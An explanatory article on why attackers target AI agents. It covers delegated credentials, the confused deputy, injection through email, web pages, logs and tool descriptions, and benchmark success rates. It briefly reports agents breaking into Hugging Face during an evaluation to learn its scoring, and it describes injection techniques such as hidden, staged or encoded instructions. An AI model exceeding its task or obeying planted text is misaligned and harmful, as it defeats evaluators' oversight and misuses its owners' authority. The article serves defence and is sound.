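# Why attackers target AI agents, and how they exploit the permissions agents hold

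## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to compromise one?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. A chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it, while an agent can search the mailbox, open the company's files, update a customer's record and send the reply itself, often with nobody watching the individual steps. Anyone who controls the agent, even partly, can use those powers. Because of this risk, the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

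### One turn of the loop

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a supplier's latest invoice and pay it if the amount matches the order. A host program, the ordinary software that runs around the model, sends the model this request and a list of tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Each tool comes with a short description of what it does and what inputs it needs.

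The model can only produce text, so to search a mailbox it writes a structured request containing the name of the mail-search tool and the supplier's name. The host program sends the request to the mail service with a credential, which is a key, token or password that proves to a system that the holder may act. The mail service checks the credential, runs the search and returns the matching messages. The host adds them as text to the model's input, and the model writes its next request, perhaps to look up the order. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another request.

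In this arrangement the model only proposes tool calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's decision to call a tool is not an authorisation decision, and that another part of the system has to judge each call as it happens. If the system checks only the credential, any well-formed call that carries it goes through. The text that tools return to the model matters just as much, because it can include untrusted content, which is anything the agent reads that an outsider could have written. Anyone who knows the address can put a message in the mailbox, so an ordinary task exposes the model to such content.

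Many agents now find and call tools on separate servers through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions. MCP's first version had no authentication, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards. MCP's developers have since adopted OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password. OAuth covers the link between the agent and the tool server. The server must then authenticate to the application behind it, such as a sales database, and South found that developers often improvise this second step. One tool call can therefore depend on two credentials, one of which is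 held on a server that the agent's owner may not run.

Users encounter most of this machinery as a connector, which is a standing, pre-authorised link between an agent and an outside application. For example, an employee approves a link to the company's file store once, and the agent uses it in later tasks without asking again.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

Security engineers care about an agent's reach, meaning all the systems, data and actions its permissions make available to it. Those permissions usually come from a user, a service account or stored keys, and a single agent may use all three.

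A user can delegate access to an agent by logging in and approving a consent screen. The service then issues a token that lets the agent act on the user's behalf. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes a design in which the token names both the agent and the user, so that anyone reading the records can see who acted for whom. In practice, people often use cruder methods. *Back to the Future*, by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people giving agents their own passwords, and developers running agents on their own computers under their own user accounts. An agent set up in either way impersonates its user and can do nearly everything the user can.

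A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. Companies have long used service accounts for stable programs that access a known set of resources, whereas an agent chooses its tools as it runs. Several people may also share one agent. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a company assistant that runs under the company's credentials, so an employee who cannot open a code repository directly can ask the assistant to fetch its contents.

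Stored keys are strings of characters kept in a configuration file or in the settings of the machine where the agent runs. They are often the fastest way to get a prototype working. But anyone who finds them can use them, and NIST's specialists report that people leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

The receiving system therefore has little besides a valid credential to identify who is making a request. South writes that logs often record an agent's call on a user's behalf exactly as they would record the user's own. If several programs and people share an account, the logs cannot even show whether a human was involved. A static key is worse, because the service accepts any caller that has it. As Surapani and colleagues point out, the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one.

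Vendors including Microsoft and Okta have begun to offer separate identities for agents, though in late 2025 South found that the competing systems worked poorly together. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST plan from February, still listed telling agents from humans among the problems to explore. Better identities would fix the logs and make it easier to cut off a misbehaving agent. But they would not show whether an agent is still doing its owner's work, because an agent that has started to follow a stranger's email still presents the same genuine identity.

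### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

The standard defence against misuse of authority is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar assistant that breaks this rule because it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The rule is hard to apply to agents because nobody can list in advance what an agent will need in order to "sort out this complaint", whereas a payroll program makes the same few calls every month. Booth and colleagues put an open question to the public about how an organisation should set least privilege when it cannot fully predict the agent's actions.

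An agent may use access that its task doesn't require, as a small experiment by Goel shows. Goel built a simple agent on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since superseded, gave it five tools and ran each test ten times. On a task that required only reading and writing files, the agent used its general command line in 40% of runs.

Ambient authority, a related but separate problem, means permissions that apply to everything a program does, regardless of the task or who caused it. If a machine holds the password to a company's cloud storage, every command the agent runs there can use the password, including one suggested by a file that a stranger wrote. In another of Goel's tests, the agent ran untrusted commands on a machine whose settings contained secrets, and it reached the secrets in all ten runs. The test shows that this failure requires no bug in the surrounding software, but ten runs in a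 purpose-built setting can't establish how often it happens in working deployments.

A program that has ambient authority and takes requests from others can become a confused deputy, meaning that an attacker with less authority tricks the program into using its authority for the attacker. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

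Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the debugging output wiped out the billing records. Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm.

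Hardy was interested in how hard it was to say who had made the mistake. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct at first and became dangerous only when someone later gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had two sets of permissions, the customer's and its own, and no way to specify which to use for a particular file. The engineers added a way to switch between them, then discovered that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, a design in which a reference to a file carries the permission to use it. A customer could then give the compiler references only to files the customer was already allowed to write.

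Confused deputies remained a problem after timesharing. A web browser can be one when a hostile page makes it send a request to another site where the user is still logged in.

An agent that reads a finance department's mail is in much the same position as the compiler, and in some respects a worse one. The Tymshare customer had an account and controlled one file name, whereas the sender of an email needs no account with the victim and may influence which tool the agent calls and what it asks the tool to do. Surapani and colleagues treat injected text as a form of the confused deputy, in which the agent acts on outside content with the authority of the person who set the task. Hardy's remedy is also hard to apply to agents. The compiler's programmers knew which output was statistics and which was debugging, but an agent's next step is determined only during the run, from the text the model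 has received, so there may be no fixed purpose to attach a permission to beforehand.

### Three kinds of compromise

An agent is compromised when an outsider controls some or all of its actions, credentials or tools. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in untrusted content that the agent reads while doing a legitimate task. The model may follow them because its owner's instructions and the attacker's reach it as the same kind of text. The attacker does not need to alter any software or see a password. In one hypothetical example, from the Australian Signals Directorate, a phishing email causes an agent that monitors email to download malware. In another, from the Coalition for Secure AI, an invoice agent changes suppliers' records and starts fraudulent payments.

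Other attackers steal an agent's credentials, the keys and tokens it uses to identify itself to services and other agents. These are easier to steal when an organisation leaves them unchanged, shares them among several agents or stores them carelessly. The attacker can then call the mail service or the database from another machine, without using the agent. Any restraint that the developers trained into the model, such as a tendency not to send payroll data to strangers, has no effect because the model takes no part in the call. Little of this is specific to AI, and NIST's specialists call it a return of weaknesses that their field has spent decades trying to eliminate.

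The remaining route is to tamper with the agent's tools or software. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow. The attacker inherits the agent's privileges through that tool, modifies contracts and approves payments, while the audit logs record these as the actions of a trusted agent. An attacker could instead replace the model. The Coalition for Secure AI lists this as a threat because the agent keeps its credentials and continues to operate with the substitute. Even an unaltered agent can gain new powers if the operator of a tool server changes what a tool does after the organisation has approved it.

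One of these routes can lead to another. A tampered tool can return text that redirects the model. In one of Goel's scenarios, instructions planted in a software project's documentation lead a coding agent to run commands that send its machine's credentials to the attacker, so the injection results in theft. The repair still depends on where the attack started. Replacing a stolen key locks out the thief, but it doesn't fix a poisoned document, because the agent will still follow the document's instructions using the new key.

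Press coverage often confuses the compromise of an agent with harmful behaviour by uncompromised models and with the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists the first separately from attacks on agents and leaves out the second. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published that August by the testing organisation METR. By that autumn, criminal and espionage groups were attacking organisations with ARTEX, an open-source framework of AI agents built for authorised security testing, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting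 tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Neither case shows an outsider taking over someone else's agent, because OpenAI's agents exceeded their task without an outsider's involvement and the groups using ARTEX directed agents they had started themselves.

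## Why would an attacker prefer an agent to an ordinary program?

An attacker with limited time and money tends to pick the target that offers the most for the effort, and some security analysts expect that target to be an agent more often in future. Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI*, a forecast from a company that sells threat intelligence, suggests that attackers may turn from conventional malware to manipulating agents, which would give them speed and scale at a lower risk of detection. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, ties the attraction to authority: the more of it an agent has, the more valuable the agent is to an attacker. But that would be just as true of a payroll program. The claim that agents make better targets than ordinary software needs more support, and it breaks down into six premises:

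1. One agent reaches many systems.
2. It already holds valid credentials for them.
3. An outsider can steer it in ordinary language to any action its tools allow.
4. It works fast, and nobody watches the individual steps.
5. Its actions look legitimate in the logs.
6. Its job makes it read what outsiders write.

### The procurement agent

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published guidance that includes a procurement scenario with most of these features. An attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits the procurement agent's access to finances, email and contracts. The organisation had granted that access to reduce friction and reviewed the permissions only once, when the agent went live. Over time, other agents came to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust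 whatever it did.

By sending an agent carefully crafted requests, an attacker can do what no ordinary user could without setting off an alert. The logs look legitimate, so the organisation is slow to notice.

The agencies invented this case as a teaching example, so it can't show how often such incidents happen. They acknowledge in their guidance that threat intelligence on agents is still immature and that industry reports mostly cover the misuse of AI platforms. Much of the damage in the example comes from the organisation's own choices. It granted the broad access, decided that one review was enough, and didn't question the trust between agents.

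### Testing the premises

How many systems an agent can reach depends on its owner. Dykstra contrasts a coding agent that can change security-sensitive code with a tool that only reads and summarises code, which offers an attacker far less. Owners have a reason to keep adding access, because an agent with no access can't do useful work. In *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes both the risk and the productivity of agents to the access people grant them. Its example is Clawdbot, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's device. In early 2026, Clawdbot gained over 85,000 stars, a mark of approval on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a single week, even as researchers pointed out that it had excessive permissions and stored credentials in plain text.

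An agentic system with wide access may also hold many secrets in one place, including its users' requests, the company's documents and the keys to its tools. The Australian Signals Directorate says in its guidance that this aggregation makes such systems attractive to attackers.

Nearly every useful agent holds credentials. Someone who breaks into a conventional program often has to hunt for passwords afterwards, whereas an agent can already log in to everything it works with. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) calls this an implicit escalation of privilege, because a confused agent can query a back-end database or delete files on a server for outsiders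 who, in a traditional design, have no direct right to do so. But a nightly backup job also has valid credentials, often for more systems than any agent. Credentials make an agent a better target than ordinary software only if the attacker also has an easy way to direct their use.

An ordinary program has a fixed set of functions, so an attacker who wants it to do something else must find a flaw and build an exploit. Text may be enough to steer an agent. Dykstra compares this to manipulating a colleague. Organisations recognise social engineering of staff as an attack and have training and procedures against it. Anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can try the same on the agent, and Dykstra considers this route broader, easier to reach and less familiar to defenders. An unsure colleague may also ask someone, while current models write in much the same confident tone whether or not they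 have good grounds.

But "any action its tools allow" is the most an attacker could achieve. A model may ignore or misread planted text, and the success rate varies a great deal with the model and its defences. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance notes that identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions, because of randomness in the model and changes in its surroundings. The guidance raises this as a problem for auditors, but it also hinders attackers. David C expects an attacker to need several tries to get the wording right, and failed tool calls along the way could reveal the attempt. Those failures can also help the attacker. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling delegation between agents, assumes an adversary who finds the limits of the agent's permissions by observing which actions succeed and which fail.

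Conventional programs usually run faster than agents, so speed alone is a weak reason for an attacker to prefer an agent. A payroll program's calls are so predictable that nobody needs to watch each step. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a person watching might catch something, but the six agencies warn that agents can outpace the people monitoring them. Dykstra adds that organisations designed their meetings, sign-offs and audits around the amount of work people produce. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) grades AI systems on five levels of autonomy. It rates a system that returns one fixed response as minimal risk, and a system that plans, acts and learns continuously as very high risk and hard to audit. The grades are judgements adapted from earlier academic and industry schemes, and are not based on measurements.

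The procurement agent's owner could require a person to approve every payment, but Dykstra worries that such approval will become a formality. An attacker can exploit reviewers' fatigue when agents generate many small changes, or create conditions in which a person approves an action without proper scrutiny because the agent has presented it as urgent. Human approval makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on how carefully people review each action.

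An agent's malicious actions appear in the logs under a trusted identity, so detection software that looks for departures from normal behaviour may miss them. The agencies add that agents' logs are long and repetitive, and that tools may act outside the monitored part of the system. In another of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete the logs no matter who asks.

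Even so, an attacker with an employee's stolen password also leaves legitimate-looking entries. An agent can leave better evidence than an ordinary program if its owner keeps the right records. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output along with its tool calls. An investigator could use these records to find the supplier's email that preceded an odd payment. The premise therefore applies best to organisations that log only which account acted and what it did.

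The last premise, about reading outsiders' text, most clearly separates agents from other powerful software. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, research from the security vendor Trend Micro, Park describes agents connected to databases and internal tools as privileged components that "read untrusted input as part of their job". Many ordinary programs, such as web servers, also read strangers' input. But a web server handles a request according to rules its programmers wrote, and a sentence in the request cannot give it a new task unless the code has a flaw. To do its job, a procurement agent has to take suppliers' emails into account when it decides what to do next.

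### Counting the attack paths

The premises reinforce each other, and a count of the ways to attack an agent makes this visible. Take an illustrative version of the procurement agent with:

- two untrusted inputs: supplier email and web pages
- three private stores: contracts, bank details and the purchase ledger
- two outward channels, meaning actions that can carry data out of the organisation: sending email and making web requests
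- two changes it can make: amending a contract and approving a payment.

To leak data, an attacker needs one input to carry instructions in, one store for the agent to read, and one channel to send the contents out. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 leak paths. A harmful change needs only an input and an action, because nothing has to leave the organisation. That adds 2 × 2 = 4 paths, for a total of 16. The stores, channels and actions correspond to assets that *Bounded Agents* says a company must protect: its confidential data, the external channels through which data could escape, and financial or operational actions that cannot be undone.

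*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) claims that an agent's attack surface grows with the product of what its owner adds, rather than the sum. The leak paths grow this way. A fourth private store, such as personnel files, adds four paths. A third outward channel, such as a chat service, adds six. A third untrusted input adds eight, bringing the total to 24, because it opens new routes both to the data and to the two changes. The effect of one more connector therefore depends on everything the agent already has, though the administrator who approves it may think of it as just one more risk.

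An invoice-matching program with fixed functions offers none of these paths unless its code has a flaw. Like an agent, it reads documents from suppliers and consults the purchase ledger, but it only compares an amount with an order and reports the result. A forged invoice might make it report the wrong amount owed, but no wording on an invoice will make it look up another supplier's bank details.

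The number of paths reflects the defender's burden, because the defender has to consider all sixteen while the attacker needs only one that works. It doesn't measure danger. One approved payment could do more harm than all twelve leaks, some of the paths may be nearly impossible in practice, and a single control can close several at once.

### What an attack is worth

An attacker deciding between targets also cares about the odds and the price. A simple estimate is:

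expected gain = (chance of takeover × value within reach) − cost of the attack

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula, adapted from research on ransomware. In that formula, the value of an attack is the profit per exploit times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. It suits an attacker who uses one technique on many victims, while the formula here suits one who is choosing how to break into a single company.

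Suppose every attack costs the same, and take some invented figures:

| Target | Chance of takeover | Value within reach | Expected gain before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Agent that reaches six such systems | 1% | $600,000 | $6,000 |
| The same agent with access to one system | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 |

In this example, the agent is twice as hard to take over as the program but still three times as attractive to an attacker. It would remain the better target until the chance of a takeover fell below a third of one percent. If the agent could access only one system, it would be half as attractive as the program. If each attack cost $1,500, an attacker would lose money on average by targeting that restricted agent, but would make an average of $500 by targeting the program and $4,500 by targeting the agent with wider access.

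So an attacker may prefer an agent even if it is harder to compromise than an ordinary program, as long as its extra reach outweighs the extra difficulty. For example, if an agent is half as likely to be taken over as a program that reaches one system, the two are equally good targets when the agent reaches two such systems, and the agent is the better target when it reaches three or more.

The example's least realistic assumption is that costs are equal. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) explains that reverse engineering a program, building an exploit and checking that it works cost about the same however many people use the program, so attackers concentrate on widely deployed systems. Carlini and colleagues note that an exploit for an application with 10,000 users is cheaper than one for an application with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand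 times cheaper.

Planting text can cost almost nothing. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examined false news reports aimed at financial trading agents built on language models. It put the cost of generating a false report at less than a cent, with no added cost for each further agent that reads the same feed. The rewards were also small. A single false report had an effect of only $30 or $125, depending on whether it pushed the agent towards buying or selling, and trading ahead of the agents' orders would earn about $10 per agent. The attacker would need many agents reading the same source to make real money. The paper treats its procedure as an upper bound on the attack that defenders must counter.

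A company's own procurement agent is the opposite case. One success could be worth a great deal, but the attacker may have to find out which tools the agent has and what its owner's approval rules are, and that knowledge may be useless against the next company. Nobody has published figures showing how the two costs compare across typical businesses. The cost of attacking ordinary software is also falling. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that AI agents make it cheaper to find and exploit flaws in small, poorly maintained programs that were once not worth the trouble. That weakens the premise that attackers will turn to agents, because it makes neglected conventional software a better target as well.

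An attacker can't always turn the valuable things an agent can reach into money. Stolen contracts need a buyer, and a bank may reverse a fraudulent payment. The attacker also has to sort valuable material from the rest, and an agent may do this better than a conventional program. Carlini and colleagues had language models search about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. A language model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of the passwords it flagged were real. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of its results were correct. The scan cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest language models and $1.50 with the conventional tool. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker pays for the model, but someone who manipulates a company's own agent might make the company pay for the search.

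All of this assumes the attacker wants money. Carlini and colleagues set aside spies and saboteurs, for whom learning a single negotiating position or halting a production line could justify almost any expense.

### Conventional targets with as much reach or more

Comparing agents only with ordinary programs favors the agents, because intruders have long had other targets that give them access to most of a company at once. One is the domain controller, a server that runs Active Directory. This is Microsoft's system for checking who users are and what they may access on a corporate network. NCSC New Zealand's *Detecting and mitigating Active Directory compromises* (2024) calls Active Directory the most widely used system of its kind in the world and says that attackers routinely target it. Help Net Security's *Active Directory compromise* (2024) says that compromising it has become "almost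 a standard step" in intrusions. An attacker who controls Active Directory can create accounts and grant them access, which is far more than a procurement agent can normally do.

Other targets can give an attacker similar power. Employees log in once through an identity provider to reach many applications, and an attacker who controls it can log in as any employee. A software build system turns source code into running programs and often installs them too. Goel describes build systems as amplifiers of privilege because an agent in a tightly restricted environment may still start a build that runs with the credentials for the company's live systems. In that case the build system has more access than the agent, and the attacker can use the agent to reach it. An administrator's laptop may have open sessions and stored keys for much of the company.

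| Target | What control of it can give | Outsiders' content in normal work | Typical way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain controller | Accounts and computers across a Windows network | Very little | A foothold inside the network, then higher privileges |
| Identity provider | Logins to every connected application | Login requests, which it handles by fixed rules | A stolen administrator account or a software flaw |
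| Build system | The software a company runs or sells | Outside code packages and contributions | A tampered package or a stolen developer credential |
| Administrator's laptop | Whatever the administrator can reach | Email and web pages, which a person reads | Phishing or malware |
| Procurement agent | Finance, email and contracts | Supplier email and web pages, which a model reads | Planted text, a tampered tool or a stolen credential |

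A domain controller gives an attacker wider reach than the procurement agent does, and an identity provider probably does too. Misuse of these other systems can also look like legitimate activity. TechNadu's *Five Eyes Alliance Agencies Provide Guidance on Protecting Active Directory from Intrusions* reports that compromises of Active Directory are hard to detect because many of the functions attackers exploit are legitimate. The trade publication SC Media quotes the same guidance as saying that detection can be difficult even for organisations with mature security operations.

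An attacker may prefer the agent because the attack is more likely to succeed. On the invented scale above, a domain controller that opened fifty systems would put $5 million within reach. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of takeover, it would yield $5,000 on average, slightly less than the agent. At twice that chance it would yield $10,000 and be clearly the better target. The ranking depends on numbers that differ between companies, and a company that neglects its domain controllers should fix that before worrying about its agents.

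Attackers also use one target to reach another. A compromised agent might give them a way into the build system or the directory, so an agent with limited access can still be worth attacking if it is the easiest place to start.

The administrator's laptop is the closest match to an agent, since it also combines broad access with a steady supply of messages from strangers. Its weak point is the administrator, who may fall for a forged request much as an agent might. But the administrator can check the request by phone and has probably had training on phishing.

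### Do permissions explain everything?

A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still argue that AI has nothing to do with it, because attackers will want any program that has access to finance, email and contracts. Goel traces many risks in autonomous cloud agents to excessive permissions and inherited authority, not to new kinds of vulnerability. Recorded Future predicts that the first data breach through an agent will very likely result from an organisation leaving permissions at their default settings. The expected-gain example also supports the sceptic, since cutting the agent's access to one system made it a poorer target than the ordinary program.

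The sceptic is right that permissions determine what an attacker can gain, and an agent with few permissions is a poor target however easily it is fooled. But permissions do not explain how an outsider gets to use them. Suppose the company gave its invoice-matching program every permission the procurement agent has. The program would become far more dangerous if someone found a flaw in it, but someone sending an email would still have no paths to exploit. With an agent that had the same permissions, the sender would have eight, six that leak information and two that make harmful changes. Companies could once keep their powerful systems away from the public and give their public-facing systems little power. Agents are useful largely because they combine wide access with constant exposure to text from outsiders.

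Conventional software has had a similar weakness. Many early websites passed visitors' input to a database in a way that let attackers insert their own commands, a flaw called SQL injection. David C recalls that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Programmers could fix that flaw in the code, but he doubts that anyone will fully fix the corresponding weakness in language models, which he calls "inherently confusable" deputies. If he is right, AI gives outsiders a lasting way to use an organisation's permissions.

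The six agencies' guidance treats AI security as part of established cyber security rather than a separate discipline, on the grounds that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats. It recommends familiar measures such as identity management, layered defences, continuous monitoring and incident response plans. It also says that agents are harder to secure than traditional systems and that their autonomy can amplify conventional risks. These positions are consistent, because a company can manage a procurement agent with the controls it already applies to powerful accounts. The company must also consider who can write the text the agent reads, which is seldom a concern for a domain controller.

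## How can text in an email or a web page take control of an agent?

A language model works on a single sequence of text. Before each step, the host program joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the descriptions of the tools and whatever the tools have returned so far. It splits the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. It generates both answers and tool calls this way.

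Any passage in the sequence can therefore affect what the agent does next. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the morning's supplier emails, and one email contains invisible text asking the agent to send recent bank statements to an outside address. Both requests are now in the same sequence. Host programs add markers to show who supplied each passage, and developers train models to give the owner's text priority. But the markers are themselves tokens, and the priority is a tendency the model learned from examples. Nothing inside the model checks whether the person whose words led to an action was entitled to ask for it.

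### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers not to treat prompt injection as a new version of SQL injection, because they would then expect a similar fix.

Programs use SQL to query databases, and SQL injection becomes possible when a programmer pastes a visitor's input into a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the database a command with a placeholder for the input, and the database works out what the command does before the input is filled in. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value rather than as part of the command.

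This works because commands and values are different things inside a database engine. In a language model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model has no separate place for data, even though the developer thinks of the CV as data.

Developers can try to detect injected text, train models to favour genuine instructions, or label untrusted passages. David C describes all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. He accepts that some of them help, and cites Microsoft's work, in which marking untrusted passages made injection harder. He is less confident in lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can endlessly reword an instruction, and he tells buyers to be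 wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

OpenAI conceded that same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Models have become much more resistant since then, but testers can vouch for that resistance only against the attacks they have tried, whereas a parameterised query is safe whatever the visitor types.

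### Who can write what an agent reads

People first discussed prompt injection as something a user did to a chatbot, for example to get around its content rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect form, in which the attacker never touches the system and the victim is someone else using it. The researchers demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. In one demonstration, Bing Chat's browser sidebar followed instructions that were on a web page but invisible to the person viewing it. These were research demonstrations on early products, and the researchers wrote at the time that effective mitigations were lacking.

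They also noticed that, unlike an exploit for ordinary software, an attack on a model might not have to specify every step. Given only a goal, the model could work out some steps itself, such as running further searches to support a false claim that the attacker had planted.

Greshake and colleagues distinguished text that an agent retrieves, such as a web page that the attacker has pushed up the search rankings, from text that the attacker delivers, such as an email. They also listed social media posts, code repositories and stored documents as places where an attacker can put such text. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) adds support tickets and the results that tools return. It is useful for a defender to know who can write to each of these channels.

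| Channel | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address |
| Shared documents | Anyone with editing rights, and whoever sent in a file such as a CV or an invoice |
| Support tickets | Any customer, and often anyone who finds the public form |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment, review or advertisement there |
| Code repositories | Contributors, and on a public project anyone who can report a bug |
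| Error logs | Anyone who can make the software fail on input they chose, because logs often quote the input |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool server, or has broken into it |
| Stored memory | The agent, and so indirectly anyone whose text it saved earlier |

Companies tend to regard the last three as internal. An engineer who asks an agent to find out why a website crashed probably thinks of the log as the company's own record, but a stranger may have written part of it by typing into a form. Tool descriptions are unusual because the host program adds them to the model's input at the start, so a tampered one can influence a task that never uses the tool. The main risk with memory is that an injection stored there can outlast the session in which it arrived.

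Users can also unknowingly paste an injection into a conversation. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a web page added hidden instructions to text that a visitor copied, so that the visitor pasted them into ChatGPT along with a question. The host program then labels the attacker's words as the user's, so training a model to trust its user more than its documents does not protect against this. Anthropic still treats this as an issue for developers. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, its guide to its current Opus model, lists pasted text in user messages among the areas where the model behaves differently from its predecessor.

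An attacker can also split an injection into stages. A short first instruction, which is easier to hide, tells the agent to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Greshake and colleagues suggested images and encoded text as other ways to get past a filter that looks for suspicious wording.

### Instructions that look like part of the job

A procurement agent can fairly easily reject an email telling it to send the company's passwords to a stranger, because the request is obviously harmful and has nothing to do with procurement. It is harder to reject an email that appears to come from a regular supplier, says the supplier has changed banks, and asks for this month's invoice to be paid into the new account. Suppliers do change banks, so the request isn't obviously harmful, and updating their details is part of the agent's job. A fraudulent message could match a genuine one word for word. The difference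 is who sent it and whether that person may change the account, and the agent can't learn either from the text.

Developers also can't solve the problem by training an agent to ignore every instruction in the material it reads. Such an agent would be useless, because it may need to act on a customer's refund request, the installation steps in a project's documentation, or a colleague's note about which figures to use. Researchers have started to include helpful instructions like these in their tests. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a benchmark covering shopping, work on GitHub and daily tasks, in which some third-party instructions are helpful. To score well, a defence has to block attacks and still let the agent finish its legitimate tasks.

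This suggests that better separation would not solve the whole problem. Even if a future model could tell perfectly which words came from its owner and which from a supplier, a procurement agent would still have to act on some of the supplier's requests and refuse others.

Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the AI security company Gray Swan, warned in late 2026 that attackers were using long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

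### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test, has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases set in simulated office work, banking, travel booking and team chat.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how a test case works. The agent gets a harmless task, such as summarising unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader. The test places an instruction with a different aim, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server, inside realistic content that the agent will read. It appears in the body of an email or a file, where an outsider's text would naturally be. When the agent has finished, a program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the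 forbidden email went out or the money moved, so no person or model has to judge whether the agent was compromised. The designers also give the agent each malicious task openly, as though the user had asked for it, to check that the agent is capable of it. Otherwise, an agent could look secure only because it was unable to make a bank transfer.

AgentDojo also records how many of the ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent that refused to do anything would have a perfect security score. Its creators acknowledged that the attacks in the original release were relatively simple, so resisting them is weak evidence that an agent could withstand a determined attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the latest models were doing so well on commonly used robustness tests that their scores no longer showed which models were more robust. OpenAI has since dropped two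 of its older injection tests for the same reason.

### Success rates in 2026

Developers publish newer figures in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has two sets of results for indirect injection. In the first, the attacker was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find successful attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra's resistance, so the score may overstate how well Astra resists other attackers.

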